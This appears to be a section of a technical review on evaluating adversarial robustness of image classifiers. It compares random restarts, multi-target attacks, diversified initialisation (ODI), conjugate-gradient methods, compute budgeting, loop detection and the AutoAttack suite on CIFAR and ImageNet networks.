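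Results on other MNIST networks fit this explanation. Croce and Hein found that the gradient-free Square Attack outperformed both versions of Auto-PGD on eight of their nine MNIST networks and matched them on the ninth. Rugged loss surfaces would produce this result because they more easily trap an attack that climbs from point to point than one that tries large random changes.

### Changes in ranking

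A gap of two points matters little if every network loses the same two points. The gaps vary, however, and they can reverse a comparison between defences. The results from Croce and Hein include several reversals on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Five restarts | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alayrac and colleagues | 62.03% | 56.27% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50.26% | 41.74% |
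| Zhang and Xu | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Zhang and Wang | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Kim and Wang | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Wong and colleagues | 46.64% | 43.22% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 46.03% | 44.28% |

The network by Alayrac and colleagues looks like the most robust of those tested at the usual budget when the attack uses restarts, but it falls more than 3 points behind the network by Carmon and colleagues when the attack uses multiple targets. The five defences just above the bottom row all seem to improve on the early network by Mądry's group under restarts, but all do worse than it under targets, four of them by 2.5 to 8.4 points.

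On ImageNet, the network with noise-removing blocks also lost its lead over the plain version when MultiTargeted replaced ordinary PGD. Gowal's group ran both attacks on the first 1,000 test images, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and 200 steps per run. The denoising network was ahead under ordinary PGD, as it had been in its designers' test against one random target, so even a test with many restarts would have supported their conclusion.

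The denoising network had 66.8% accuracy on unchanged images, 2.7 points above the plain network's 64.1%, but it had no lead under attack. Gowal and colleagues suggest that attacks can reach fewer wrong classes on the denoising network, so more of the ordinary runs would head toward classes they can't reach. The test used only 1,000 images, so it could have missed a real difference of about a point.

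A ranking of defended networks can also depend on the perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recomputed rankings over a range of budgets. All ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. A stronger attack therefore settles the order of two networks only for the budget tested.

### Transformers and other recent networks

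Both direct comparisons used convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters. Many recent classifiers are transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them. The newer studies of transformers use different numbers of steps for restarts and targets, but their results still indicate whether the earlier pattern holds.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 29 leading networks from RobustBench in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Their results include a single untargeted run of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and the full AutoAttack, which contains the nine-target version of Auto-PGD. The rest of AutoAttack seems to add little. *MixedNUTS* (2024), which presents a method for combining accurate and robust classifiers, reports that the other two attacks rarely broke an image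 that both Auto-PGD attacks had missed.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 to 2.8 points lower than under the single untargeted run on the three ImageNet transformers, and 2.5 to 3 points lower on most of the ImageNet convolutional networks. Transformers therefore do not seem to respond very differently. Restarts would have closed part of each gap, but much of it would remain if they add as little as they did on most CIFAR-10 networks.

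A better untargeted loss closed nearly all of this gap. Xie and colleagues propose an attack that maximises the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the true-class probability. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, it optimises only one of these two terms. A single run came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 networks. On Swin-L, a large transformer, it left accuracy at 57.35%, compared with 57.26% for AutoAttack and 59.69% for the untargeted Auto-PGD run.

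Multiple-target attacks still succeeded on some images that this attack missed. Adding nine-target Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy of Swin-L to 57.20% and that of a vision transformer, ViT-B, from 52.82% to 52.57%. On ten CIFAR-10 networks, Xie's group tried adding each of 16 other attacks in turn. A multiple-target attack was always the best addition or tied for best, lowering accuracy by 0.05 to 0.52 points. It used nine runs where most of the others used one, so part of its advantage may come from the extra steps.

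Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, attribute gains like these to variety in the wrong classes that an attack explores. Changing the target varies the wrong class directly. Changing the starting point can vary it by chance, or more deliberately with the output-diversified starts of *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020). Yamamura and colleagues designed their attack to produce this variety within one untargeted run. Each step combines the current gradient with the previous direction, which makes the attack move further and change its leading wrong class more often. With the DLR loss, it reduced the accuracy of a ViT-B network to 55.82%, compared with 57.30% for untargeted Auto-PGD, and of a Swin-B network to 56.96%, compared with 58.04%. The gains were generally larger on ImageNet, which has many more wrong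 classes, than on CIFAR-10.

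## Starting points chosen for diversity

Starting points sampled uniformly at random differ at almost every pixel, but the network's logits are nearly the same for all of them, so many runs move towards the same wrong class. Several attacks therefore choose the starting point, or the first steps of the run, to vary the logits.

### Why random noise barely changes the output

Suppose a logit is a linear function of the 3,072 colour values, and its gradient is +1 or −1 at each of them. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction raises the logit by $3072\,\epsilon$. Uniform noise raises it at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels out. The standard deviation of the total is

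$$\epsilon \sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,\epsilon$$

or about 1% of what the attacker achieves. Real gradients are less even, which narrows the gap, but random noise is still a very inefficient way to move a logit.

*Diversity can be Transferred* shows the same effect on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Yusuke Tashiro and two colleagues drew ten starts for each of 100 images and measured the average distance between the logits of each pair of starts. It was 0.38 for uniform starts. Taking two PGD steps from each start increased it only to 0.43, probably because all the runs were maximizing the same loss. With the group's own method, the average distance was 6.41.

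### Output-diversified initialisation

Tashiro's group calls this method output-diversified initialisation, or ODI. It picks a random direction in the space of logits and moves the image so that the logits change in that direction. For each restart, the attack does the following:

1. Draw a point $x^{(0)}$ uniformly from the allowed region.
2. Draw a direction $w$ with one component per class, each uniform between −1 and 1.
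3. Take two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of logits $w^\top z$.
4. Run an ordinary attack from the resulting point.

The gradient steps in item 3 are

$$v(x, w) = \frac{\nabla_x \big(w^\top z(x)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x \big(w^\top z(x)\big)\big\|_2} \qquad\quad x^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{Proj}_{S(x)}\!\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\, \operatorname{sign}\big(v(x^{(k)}, w)\big)\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. For a picture of a cat, the direction might be 0.5 for cat, −0.8 for dog and 0.9 for frog. The two steps then favour "frog" and "cat" over "dog", and the next restart may do the reverse. The method does not use the true label, so it can also raise the true-class logit.

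Dividing the gradient by its length makes no difference here, because the attack uses only the sign of each component. It matters when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, because the attack then doesn't apply the sign function.

The usual step size is $\epsilon$. Two such steps can carry a pixel from one edge of its range to the other, so the initial noise has little influence on where the run begins. Each step takes about as much computation as a PGD step. The exact settings matter little. When the group tried 2 to 16 steps of various sizes on a CIFAR-10 network, the average accuracy under attack stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%.

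### Between random restarts and explicit targets

The harder one-dimensional example from earlier shows how ODI differs from the other two remedies. The classifier's only error there is to predict class 2 at the far left, and an attack from a uniform start finds it about 13% of the time. ODI is equally likely to pick $w$ or $-w$ as its direction, so its opening steps go left half the time. When they do, two steps of size $\epsilon$ reach the left edge from any start, and the classifier is already wrong there.

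ODI therefore needs five runs for a 95% chance of success. Uniform starts need about 21, and explicit targeting needs two, one for each wrong class.

A targeted run also follows a direction in logit space. If $w$ is 1 for the target, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, then $w^\top z$ is the logit difference $z_t - z_y$. MultiTargeted follows that direction for the whole run, whereas ODI follows a random direction for two steps and then switches to the untargeted loss, which determines the wrong class. A poor direction therefore does less harm in ODI, but its runs are not guaranteed to try every class.

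Tashiro's group also tried using the targeted directions only for the opening steps. With 20 restarts of PGD, this worked slightly better than random directions, reducing the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues to 44.33% rather than 44.45%. The group suggests that steps towards a target already act as part of the attack.

The result was different for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change. On ImageNet, it needed an average change of 1.32 with random directions, 1.58 with plain noise and 2.30 with targeted directions. According to the group, targeted directions did worst because they always point away from the true class, which limits their variety.

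### What the diversified starts gain

The main comparison used 20 restarts and the margin loss. ODI replaced the first two steps of each run, so the attack took the same number of steps with or without it.

| Network | Steps per run | Uniform starts | ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet, denoising network | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

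The CIFAR-10 result took 400 steps per image and is slightly below the 44.51% that Gowal's group reached with 180,000 steps of tuned PGD from uniform starts.

The gain on MNIST was only ten images out of 10,000. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ODI helps more on networks with more nonlinear transformations, where varied pixels are less likely to give varied outputs. But Gowal's group found that gradients varied more on the MNIST network than on the CIFAR-10 ones, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The step size may explain the small gain better. The MNIST budget is 0.3, and Tashiro's group judged steps of that length unsuitable for exploring such a large region.

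The group therefore used 50 opening steps of size 0.05 in a tuned version of the attack on MNIST. With 1,000 restarts of 1,000 steps each, this version lowered accuracy to 88.13%, while tuned PGD lowered it to 88.21% using 1.8 times as many runs.

On CIFAR-10, the tuned ODI attack made 20 runs of 150 steps and reduced accuracy to 44.00%. MultiTargeted had reduced it to 44.03%, using 180,000 steps by the group's count. The results differ by three images, but ODI used a sixtieth of the steps. That ratio exaggerates ODI's advantage, because most of MultiTargeted's steps gained very little. Croce and Hein's nine-target attack had already reached 44.28% on this network in 900 steps. The tuned ODI attack also shrank its step size during each run, which may partly explain why it needed fewer steps.

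ODI is a poor choice for a tester who can run the attack only once. The first diversified run was sometimes worse than a plain one, because a random direction can lead to a poor local maximum. ODI helps over several restarts, when at least one of the directions is likely to be useful.

Tashiro's group also tested six defended CIFAR-10 networks. Going from one uniform start to 20 lowered their measured accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing the 20 uniform starts with ODI lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. This replacement also made the top two networks swap places in the ranking and moved the third to last, as its measured accuracy fell from 56.49% to 39.52%.

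### Learning directions from earlier successes

ODI draws its directions without regard to the network under attack. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether some directions work better than others. They attacked 11 defended networks with 50 diversified restarts and recorded the directions that succeeded. If all directions worked equally well, each component of the recorded directions would average about zero.

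On most networks, the average was negative for the true class and positive for the class the classifier ended up predicting, as expected, since such a start already moves the image towards an error. But on some networks, the average was also positive for the true class. On one, it was positive for the true class and negative for the eventual wrong class, so the attack worked better when it began by moving away from the error. Liu's group suspects gradient masking. If the gradient near the original image is misleading, moving away from that area first could help even if it briefly makes the classifier more confident.

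The group's adaptive direction initialisation uses these patterns. The first restart is ordinary ODI. The attack then sums the directions that led to misclassification and keeps only the sign of each component. For later restarts, it draws the true-class component between −0.5 and 0.1 if the sign is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive. It picks one other class at random and sets its component to 0.8 or −0.8, matching the sign for that class. The remaining components stay random, which keeps the starts varied.

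To test whether the learned signs matter, Liu and colleagues also ran the attack with the directions reversed. Each version had five runs of 30 steps. The table shows results for five of the 11 networks.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Reversed | Random (ODI) | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Zhang and Wang | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Kim and Wang | 41.14% | 37.95% | 37.19% |
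| Zhang and Xu | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Jin and Rinard | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

The learned directions lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points on seven of the 11 networks, and reversing them barely weakened the attack. On the other four, shown in the last rows of the table, they lowered accuracy by 0.39 to 2.51 points, and reversing them made the attack much weaker. Three of these four also lost more than 11 points of accuracy when Croce and Hein switched from random restarts to multiple targets. Learning the direction therefore helps most on networks whose gradients are already suspect, and adds little on ordinary adversarially trained ones.

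Liu's group also tested each attack with five runs of 100 steps. On three ordinary defended networks, ODI lowered accuracy by 0.37 to 0.91 points compared with uniform starts, and the learned directions lowered it by another 0.04 to 0.15 points. On the network by Zhang and Wang, accuracy was 52.98% with uniform starts, 38.56% with ODI and 37.92% with learned directions.

The same test included a multiple-target attack, which did little better than uniform starts on the three ordinary networks. But this attack used only three targets, and its results were much weaker than those of AutoAttack, which targets all nine wrong classes. The test is therefore not good evidence that diversified starts outperform a full multiple-target attack.

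### Random step sizes

*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ordinary uniform start but also adds variety during the run by randomising the step size. At every step, the attack draws a separate step size for each colour value, uniformly between 0 and $2a$, so the average is $a$. Two pixels with the same gradient sign may then move by very different amounts, which makes the run less likely to loop among the same few points.

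The group tested this on Mądry's networks.

| Attack, one run | CIFAR-10 | Attack, one run | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, fixed size | 47.04% | 100 steps, fixed size | 92.52% |
| 20 steps, random size | 45.92% | 100 steps, random size | 91.68% |
| 100 steps, fixed size | 45.29% | 500 steps, fixed size | 91.91% |
| 100 steps, random size | 45.20% | 500 steps, random size | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, ten restarts of 20 ordinary steps left 45.21% of images correctly classified, and one run of 100 random steps did as well with half the computation. But one run of 100 ordinary steps fooled only nine fewer images than the random steps did. Chiang and colleagues write that the advantage of their method grows with the number of steps, and their plots of averages over several trials show this, but in these CIFAR-10 figures it shrinks from 1.12 points to 0.09.

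The gain on MNIST lasted longer, at 0.84 points after 100 steps and 0.91 after 500. Random steps also made the attack less sensitive to the average step size, but they did not remove the need for restarts on MNIST, where the tuned attack by Gowal's group reached 89.03% with 50 runs of 100 steps.

### Conjugate-gradient updates

Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), an attack from 2022, makes the run itself cover more ground. It replaces the gradient $g^{(k)}$ with a direction $s^{(k)}$ that also depends on the previous one:

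$$s^{(k)} = g^{(k)} + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)} \qquad\quad x^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{Proj}_{S(x)}\!\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \operatorname{sign}\big(s^{(k)}\big)\Big)$$

ACG recomputes the coefficient $\beta^{(k)}$ at each step from the last two gradients and the previous direction. It uses the same step-size rule as Auto-PGD, but it moves further at each step and tries more wrong classes along the way.

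A very large coefficient defeats this purpose. Suppose the gradient at some pixel is −30 and the previous direction was 2. With $\beta = 10$, the new direction is −30 + 20 = −10, which has the same sign as the gradient. With $\beta = 500$, the new direction is −30 + 1,000 = 970, and the gradient has no influence on the sign. Yamamura and colleagues found that the coefficient's average size reached about 500 at some steps, although the ratio of gradient to direction was mostly below 10.

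ReACG, a successor to ACG, checks whether the coefficient is larger than the average ratio. If it is, ReACG recomputes the coefficient from gradients scaled to unit length and uses the new value if it is smaller. ReACG also keeps its steps long for more of the run, because it can first halve the step size after 43% of the steps instead of 22%.

Yamamura's group compared single 100-step runs of Auto-PGD, ACG and ReACG on 30 defended networks. ReACG gave the lowest accuracy on 25 of them with the margin loss and on 28 with the DLR loss. It usually lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points more than ACG did. The group also counted how many different classes became the leading wrong class during each run. Fewer images had the same leading wrong class throughout the run with ReACG, which supports the idea that the extra movement increases diversity.

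On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, ACG typically overtook its successor, ReACG, in runs of 400 steps or more, but ReACG stayed ahead on ImageNet at every length up to 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD did better than both on some networks by Bai and colleagues, though ReACG fooled those networks on some images where Auto-PGD had failed. Random restarts still lowered the measured accuracy under both conjugate-gradient attacks, so variety within a run does not make restarts redundant.

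### A better opening for Auto-PGD

Al-Najjar and Jelasity changed only the beginning of the run, switching to cross-entropy for the initial gradient. Auto-PGD's first step is long enough to move every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its range, so the initial gradient in effect determines a new starting point.

The opening steps then maximise the negative of the targeted DLR loss for the class that currently ranks tenth. With a target ranked this low, the negated loss rises when the true-class logit falls. It also rises when the third- and fourth-largest logits rise. The opening steps therefore weaken the true class and strengthen two classes that an ordinary margin-loss run would not act on at first. This may be why they help, although the paper describes them only as a push away from the tenth class.

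The attack stops these steps once the tenth-ranked classes stabilize. It tracks the share of images whose tenth-ranked class has not changed since the previous step, and switches to the ordinary DLR loss when that share changes by more than its average change so far.

Four of the networks, all from Wang and colleagues, also appear in the tests by Yamamura's group, which allows a comparison. The three untargeted attacks in the table each made one run of 100 steps with the DLR loss, apart from the changed opening.

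| Network | Auto-PGD | ReACG | Auto-PGD, new opening | Auto-PGD, separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 68.23% | 67.80% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 71.61% | 71.13% | 70.74% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 39.59% | 39.27% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-100, larger | 43.92% | 43.32% | 42.88% | 42.70% |

The new opening lowered accuracy on these networks by 0.33 to 0.44 points more than ReACG did and came within 0.18 points of the targeted attack. Most of the improvement came from the cross-entropy gradient. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, that change alone lowered accuracy to 67.67%, and the extra opening steps lowered it by another 0.23 points. Starting with the DLR loss and continuing with cross-entropy worked much worse, leaving accuracy at 69.55%.

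In 12 tests, Al-Najjar and Jelasity found the largest accuracy gap between the attack with the new opening and the targeted attack on a network that recognizes house numbers. Its accuracy was 64.72% under the new attack and 64.02% under the targeted one. In the eight tests with a single restart, the new attack was five to eight times as fast as the targeted one.

Attacks can also combine these methods. Yamamura et al., in *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency*, conclude that restarts alone add only limited variety. Their attack combines several search directions and losses with multiple targets. It outperformed other recent attacks on about 88% of 41 convolutional networks and on all ten more advanced networks they tested, including transformers.

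## Dividing a fixed compute budget

Diversified starts and better opening steps make each run more likely to succeed, but a tester still has to decide how many runs to make, how long each should be and which images to attack. Nearly all of an attack's computing time goes into gradient evaluations, one for each step on each image.

### What a test costs

The cost depends mainly on the images that the attack fails to break. If $N_s$ images survive and the attack makes $R$ runs of $K$ steps against each of $T$ targets, those images alone take

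$$\text{gradient evaluations} = N_s \times K \times R \times T$$

An untargeted attack has $T = 1$. Suppose a network classifies 8,700 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly before the attack and about 4,400 after it, roughly as the network by Mądry's group does. With 20 runs of 100 steps each, the images still classified correctly take 4,400 × 100 × 20 = 8.8 million evaluations. Twenty runs against each of nine targets would take 79.2 million.

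The 4,300 images that break add very little computation, provided the attack drops each one as soon as it succeeds. Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 defended networks with PGD and found that a breakable image took a median of two or three steps and a mean of three to eight. At five steps each, the 4,300 images would take 21,500 evaluations, or about 0.2% of the number used on the images that survive. Images that break late take more evaluations, but there are few of them. If 100 images broke only in the eleventh run, they would add a little over 100,000 evaluations, or about 1% of the number used on the surviving images.

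Not all software makes this saving. Doldo's group reports that the standard PGD code in three public libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, did not check for success during a run. An attack that completes all 20 runs on all 8,700 images takes 17.4 million evaluations and reaches the same result.

Robust networks therefore take more compute to test. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack succeeded on the median image after three steps, so testing 10,000 images might take tens of thousands of evaluations. A CIFAR-10 network with 75% robust accuracy would take 15 million evaluations under the 20-run attack.

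Dropping broken images also makes five runs take less than five times as long as one. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) timed Auto-PGD on a CIFAR-10 network by Ding and colleagues. One run of 100 steps took 6 minutes 45 seconds, and five runs took 22 minutes 6 seconds, or 3.3 times as long. The network classified 84% of the images correctly before the attack and 51% after the first run. If each later run attacked only the images still classified correctly, five runs should take about 3.4 times as long as one, close to the measured ratio.

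Testing at several perturbation budgets multiplies the compute again, because PGD needs a separate attack for each budget, as *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) points out. The attack in that paper searches for the smallest successful change instead. A tester who stays with PGD can save some work by starting with the smallest budget. An adversarial example at 2/255 also lies inside the box for 4/255, so at each larger budget the tester needs to attack only the images for which the smaller budgets produced no adversarial example.

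### More steps or more runs

Let $p_K$ be the chance that one run of $K$ steps breaks a given image. With $B$ steps to spend on the image, the tester can make $B/K$ runs, and the earlier formula for repeated runs gives a chance of success of

$$1 - (1 - p_K)^{B/K}$$

If $B$ steps are divided into runs of $K$ steps, each with a small chance $p_K$ of success, the chance that at least one run succeeds is roughly $B \times p_K / K$. Longer runs therefore help only while $p_K$ grows at least in proportion to $K$. Suppose the chance of breaking an image is 0.2% in a 20-step run, 3% in a 100-step run and 4% in a 500-step run. With 2,000 steps in total, the chance of at least one success is 18% for a hundred 20-step runs, 46% for twenty 100-step runs and 15% for four 500-step runs. The 20-step runs stop before they reach a peak in the loss, and the 500-step runs use most of their steps after reaching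 one.

The results are less clear-cut on real networks. Yamamura and colleagues compared five runs of 100 steps with a single run of 500, using the conjugate-gradient attack ACG with the margin loss. Of the 42 CIFAR-10 networks, the five runs broke more images on 20, the single run broke more on 20, and the remaining two were ties. The five runs did better on 14 of 17 CIFAR-100 networks and on all five ImageNet networks. Across all 64 networks, the largest difference was 0.45 points, and most were below 0.1. The choice hardly matters for this attack, though restarts may have a slight advantage when there are more wrong classes to explore.

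This may not carry over to other attacks. ACG uses the step-size rule of Auto-PGD, which sets its checkpoints at fixed fractions of the run, so a 500-step run takes large steps for longer than a 100-step run before it narrows its search. PGD with a fixed step size cannot adapt to the length of the run, and Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

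Doldo and colleagues also found little benefit from longer runs. They ran fixed-step PGD on seven CIFAR networks with limits of 500 and 1,000 steps. Doubling the limit left the accuracy of four networks unchanged and lowered that of the other three by at most 0.09 points, or nine images. In the earlier *MemLoss* tests, a single 1,000-step run gained less than 20 runs of 40 steps did, although the 20 runs took only 800 steps in total.

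Gowal and colleagues write that the best balance between steps and restarts is unclear when computing time is limited. They offer only a rule of thumb, which is to tune a single run first and then add restarts. They usually start with the Adam update rule, the margin loss and a step size that shrinks during the run.

Tuning need not use much of the budget. Trying 12 combinations of settings on 1,000 images, with one run of 100 steps each, takes about 530,000 evaluations if 440 images survive each time, which is 6% of the 8.8 million in the example above. Tuning can easily improve the attack more than 6% more restarts would, especially on networks where the usual step size works badly.

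Using a better attack can help more than increasing the budget. Yamamura and colleagues found that one run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the 64 networks. Both attacks took about the same time per step.

### Stopping a run that loops

With a fixed step size and no momentum, each point in a PGD run depends only on the point before it. If the run returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same sequence forever. The attack stops when it finds an adversarial example, so that sequence contains none and further steps cannot succeed.

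Suppose an attack can change each pixel by up to 8 levels and uses a step size of 2. All pixels but one have reached the edge of their range, and their gradients keep pushing them outwards. The remaining pixel has moved by 4 levels, where its gradient is positive. The next step takes it to 6, where the gradient is negative, and the step after that returns it to 4. The loss peaks somewhere between 4 and 6, but the run can only alternate between those two values.

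Doldo's group uses this to end runs early. After each step, the attack computes a short fingerprint of the current change to the image and compares it with those of all earlier steps in the run. A match means the run has begun to loop, so the attack can stop or jump to a new random start without missing anything the old run could still have found. The method does not work for attacks with momentum or a changing step size, because their next step depends on more than the current point. It also fails if the network is random.

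With a limit of 1,000 steps, loop detection saved between 1.7% and 96.4% of the steps without changing the measured accuracy of any of the 12 networks. The table shows six of these networks, using RobustBench names for those without a common name.

| Network | Mean steps on an unbroken image | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 35 | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 41 | 95.6% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 91 | 90.8% |
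| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 542 | 45.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 583 | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 983 | 1.7% |

The saving in time was usually similar to the saving in steps. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, it was somewhat smaller, at 35%. On the two networks where loops were rare, the checks made the attack up to 2% slower.

Loop detection saves the most steps when the step limit is high. On ConvNeXt-L, it reduced the full attack from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million, but a plain 100-step attack would have taken only about 2.9 million. With a limit of 100 steps, detection saved 20% to 60% on several networks. It still has an advantage over a low fixed limit because it ends only the runs that can no longer succeed.

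The tester can use the saved steps for jumps to new starts, but in the tests described earlier the jumps lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points. On the CIFAR-100 XCiT-L12 network, they lowered accuracy by 0.25 points and raised the number of steps on unbroken images from 160,000 to 1.9 million. The extra steps would probably have lowered accuracy more in runs against separate targets.

### Fixed steps against Auto-PGD

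Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD partly to avoid such loops, and it beat fixed-step PGD on most of their networks. Doldo and colleagues report the opposite from a comparison on seven networks, using the cross-entropy loss for both attacks. They ran Auto-PGD five times for 100 steps each, and fixed-step PGD once for up to 500 steps, stopping at the first loop.

| Network | Auto-PGD | Fixed-step PGD |
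|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 56.48% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 51.01% | 40.30% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 69.35% | 62.02% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 58.38% | 59.61% |

Fixed-step PGD did better on five of the seven networks, and by 7 to 11 points on four of those. The two studies mostly tested different networks, which could explain their opposite results, but both tested the network by Carmon and colleagues. On that network, they used the same perturbation budget and loss, and both ran Auto-PGD five times for 100 steps each.

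Croce and Hein measured 61.86% accuracy under fixed-step PGD with the same step size, close to the 62.02% in the table. Under Auto-PGD, however, they measured 61.47%, almost 8 points below the later figure. Even a single run of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 61.74% in their tests, so the number of steps or restarts cannot explain the disagreement.

The loss is an unlikely explanation too. Doldo's group reports that replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss barely changed its Auto-PGD results. In the earlier study, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced the accuracy of Carmon's network to 60.64%. Yamamura and colleagues independently ran the attack with the margin loss and measured 60.41%, compared with 60.48% in Croce and Hein's tests.

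Two groups obtained nearly the same strength from Auto-PGD on this network, but the third obtained a much weaker attack, although its code and settings should have been the same. The most likely explanation is a fault in the third group's Auto-PGD runs, such as a wrong setting or a software conflict, though neither paper establishes the cause. The other three large gaps may have the same cause. Auto-PGD did better on two of the three networks where the attacks came within 1.3 points of each other.

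Doldo and colleagues also make the fair objection that fixed-step PGD would have been stronger in the earlier comparison if each run had moved to a new start on reaching a loop, instead of spending the rest of its 100 steps there. This could matter on networks where runs loop after 35 or 40 steps, but hardly on Carmon's network, where runs on unbroken images had a median length of 442 steps.

The correction would probably be small, but so is Auto-PGD's advantage on many ordinary adversarially trained networks. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more than PGD with a fixed step size of $\epsilon/4$ did, by 0.39 points on Carmon's network, 0.27 on Mądry's and 0.06 on one by Rice and colleagues. A tester who has chosen a sensible step size would gain more on such networks by adding targets than by switching to Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD is more useful when nobody has tuned the step size, because its rule avoids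 the worst choices.

### Cheap attacks first

Under the worst-case rule, the order of the attacks does not change which images survive all of them, but it can change the cost. Suppose attack A takes $c_A$ steps per image and breaks a share $q_A$ of the images, and attack B takes $c_B$ steps and breaks a share $q_B$. If the second attack runs only on the survivors of the first, the average cost per image is

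$$\text{A first: } c_A + (1 - q_A)\,c_B \qquad\quad \text{B first: } c_B + (1 - q_B)\,c_A$$

Running A first uses fewer steps on average when $q_A / c_A > q_B / c_B$, so the tester should begin with the attack that breaks more images per step. In the example with 8,700 images, suppose a 20-step attack breaks 4,000 of them and a 2,000-step attack breaks 4,300, including all of those 4,000. Running the short attack first takes an average of 1,100 steps per image, compared with 2,010 in the reverse order.

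This calculation assumes that the long attack takes all its steps even on images it breaks early. If it stops at the first success, most breakable images need only a few steps in either order, and the saving nearly disappears. Images that neither attack breaks must go through both in either order. Doldo and colleagues recommend running PGD with loop detection first, so that slower methods need to run only on the images it fails to break.

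### Discarding unpromising images

Survivors account for almost the whole cost, so the only way to save much more is to give up on some of them. Adaptive Auto Attack, the attack by Liu and colleagues that also learns its starting directions, does this at every restart. It sorts the remaining images by their margin loss and discards those with the lowest values, which are the furthest from an error. The share it discards at restart $r$ is

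$$\varsigma_r = \phi + r\,\iota$$

where $\phi$ is the initial rate and $\iota$ is the increase per restart. With both set to 10%, for example, the rate would be 20% at restart 1 and 30% at restart 2. The attack then gives the remaining images more steps than before. If a tester discards half of 4,400 survivors, the other half can have twice as many runs for the same cost.

To justify the rule, Liu's group attacked five defended networks with up to 2,000 iterations per image and marked the images that broke. It then repeated the attack and tracked how those images ranked by loss. They were typically in the top 60% after 100 iterations and later rose to the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. Because loss is a poor predictor of which images will break until later in the attack, the rule discards a small share of images at first and a larger share as the attack continues.

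In tests on nearly 50 defended networks, the complete attack reduced their accuracy more than existing methods did, using about a tenth as many iterations on average. The attack used both the discarding rule and the learned starting directions, so these tests do not measure the effect of discarding alone.

The rule may discard an image that a later run would have broken. If the tester counts discarded images as robust, the accuracy under attack is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it may be looser than necessary. The evidence for the rule is also limited, because the group classed every image that survived 2,000 iterations as hard to attack. Some of them may have had adversarial examples that its attack missed, and the experiment could not show how those images ranked.

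The harder one-dimensional example from earlier shows how this can happen. From most starting points, a run on the margin loss ends at $\delta = 1$ with a loss of −0.5, although an adversarial example exists at the other end of the range. If class 2 did not exist, the input would be robust, but the run would end at the same point with the same loss, so ranking by loss could not distinguish the two inputs. Vanishing gradients can cause a similar problem by leaving the loss low on images that a different attack would break easily.

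Discarding unpromising images is safest after the attack has tried several kinds of run on each image, including at least one against each likely target. A tester can also postpone these images and return to them with whatever budget is left.

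## Restarts and targets in standard attack suites

Most researchers use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks by Croce and Hein that fixes every setting in advance, including the number of runs, steps and targets. AutoAttack uses no random restarts and spends most of its gradient steps on targeted runs.

### What AutoAttack runs

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps |
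| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | 9, one per target | 100 steps |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), targeted | 9, one per target | 100 steps |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 1 | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, which takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. The settings are the same for every network and data set.

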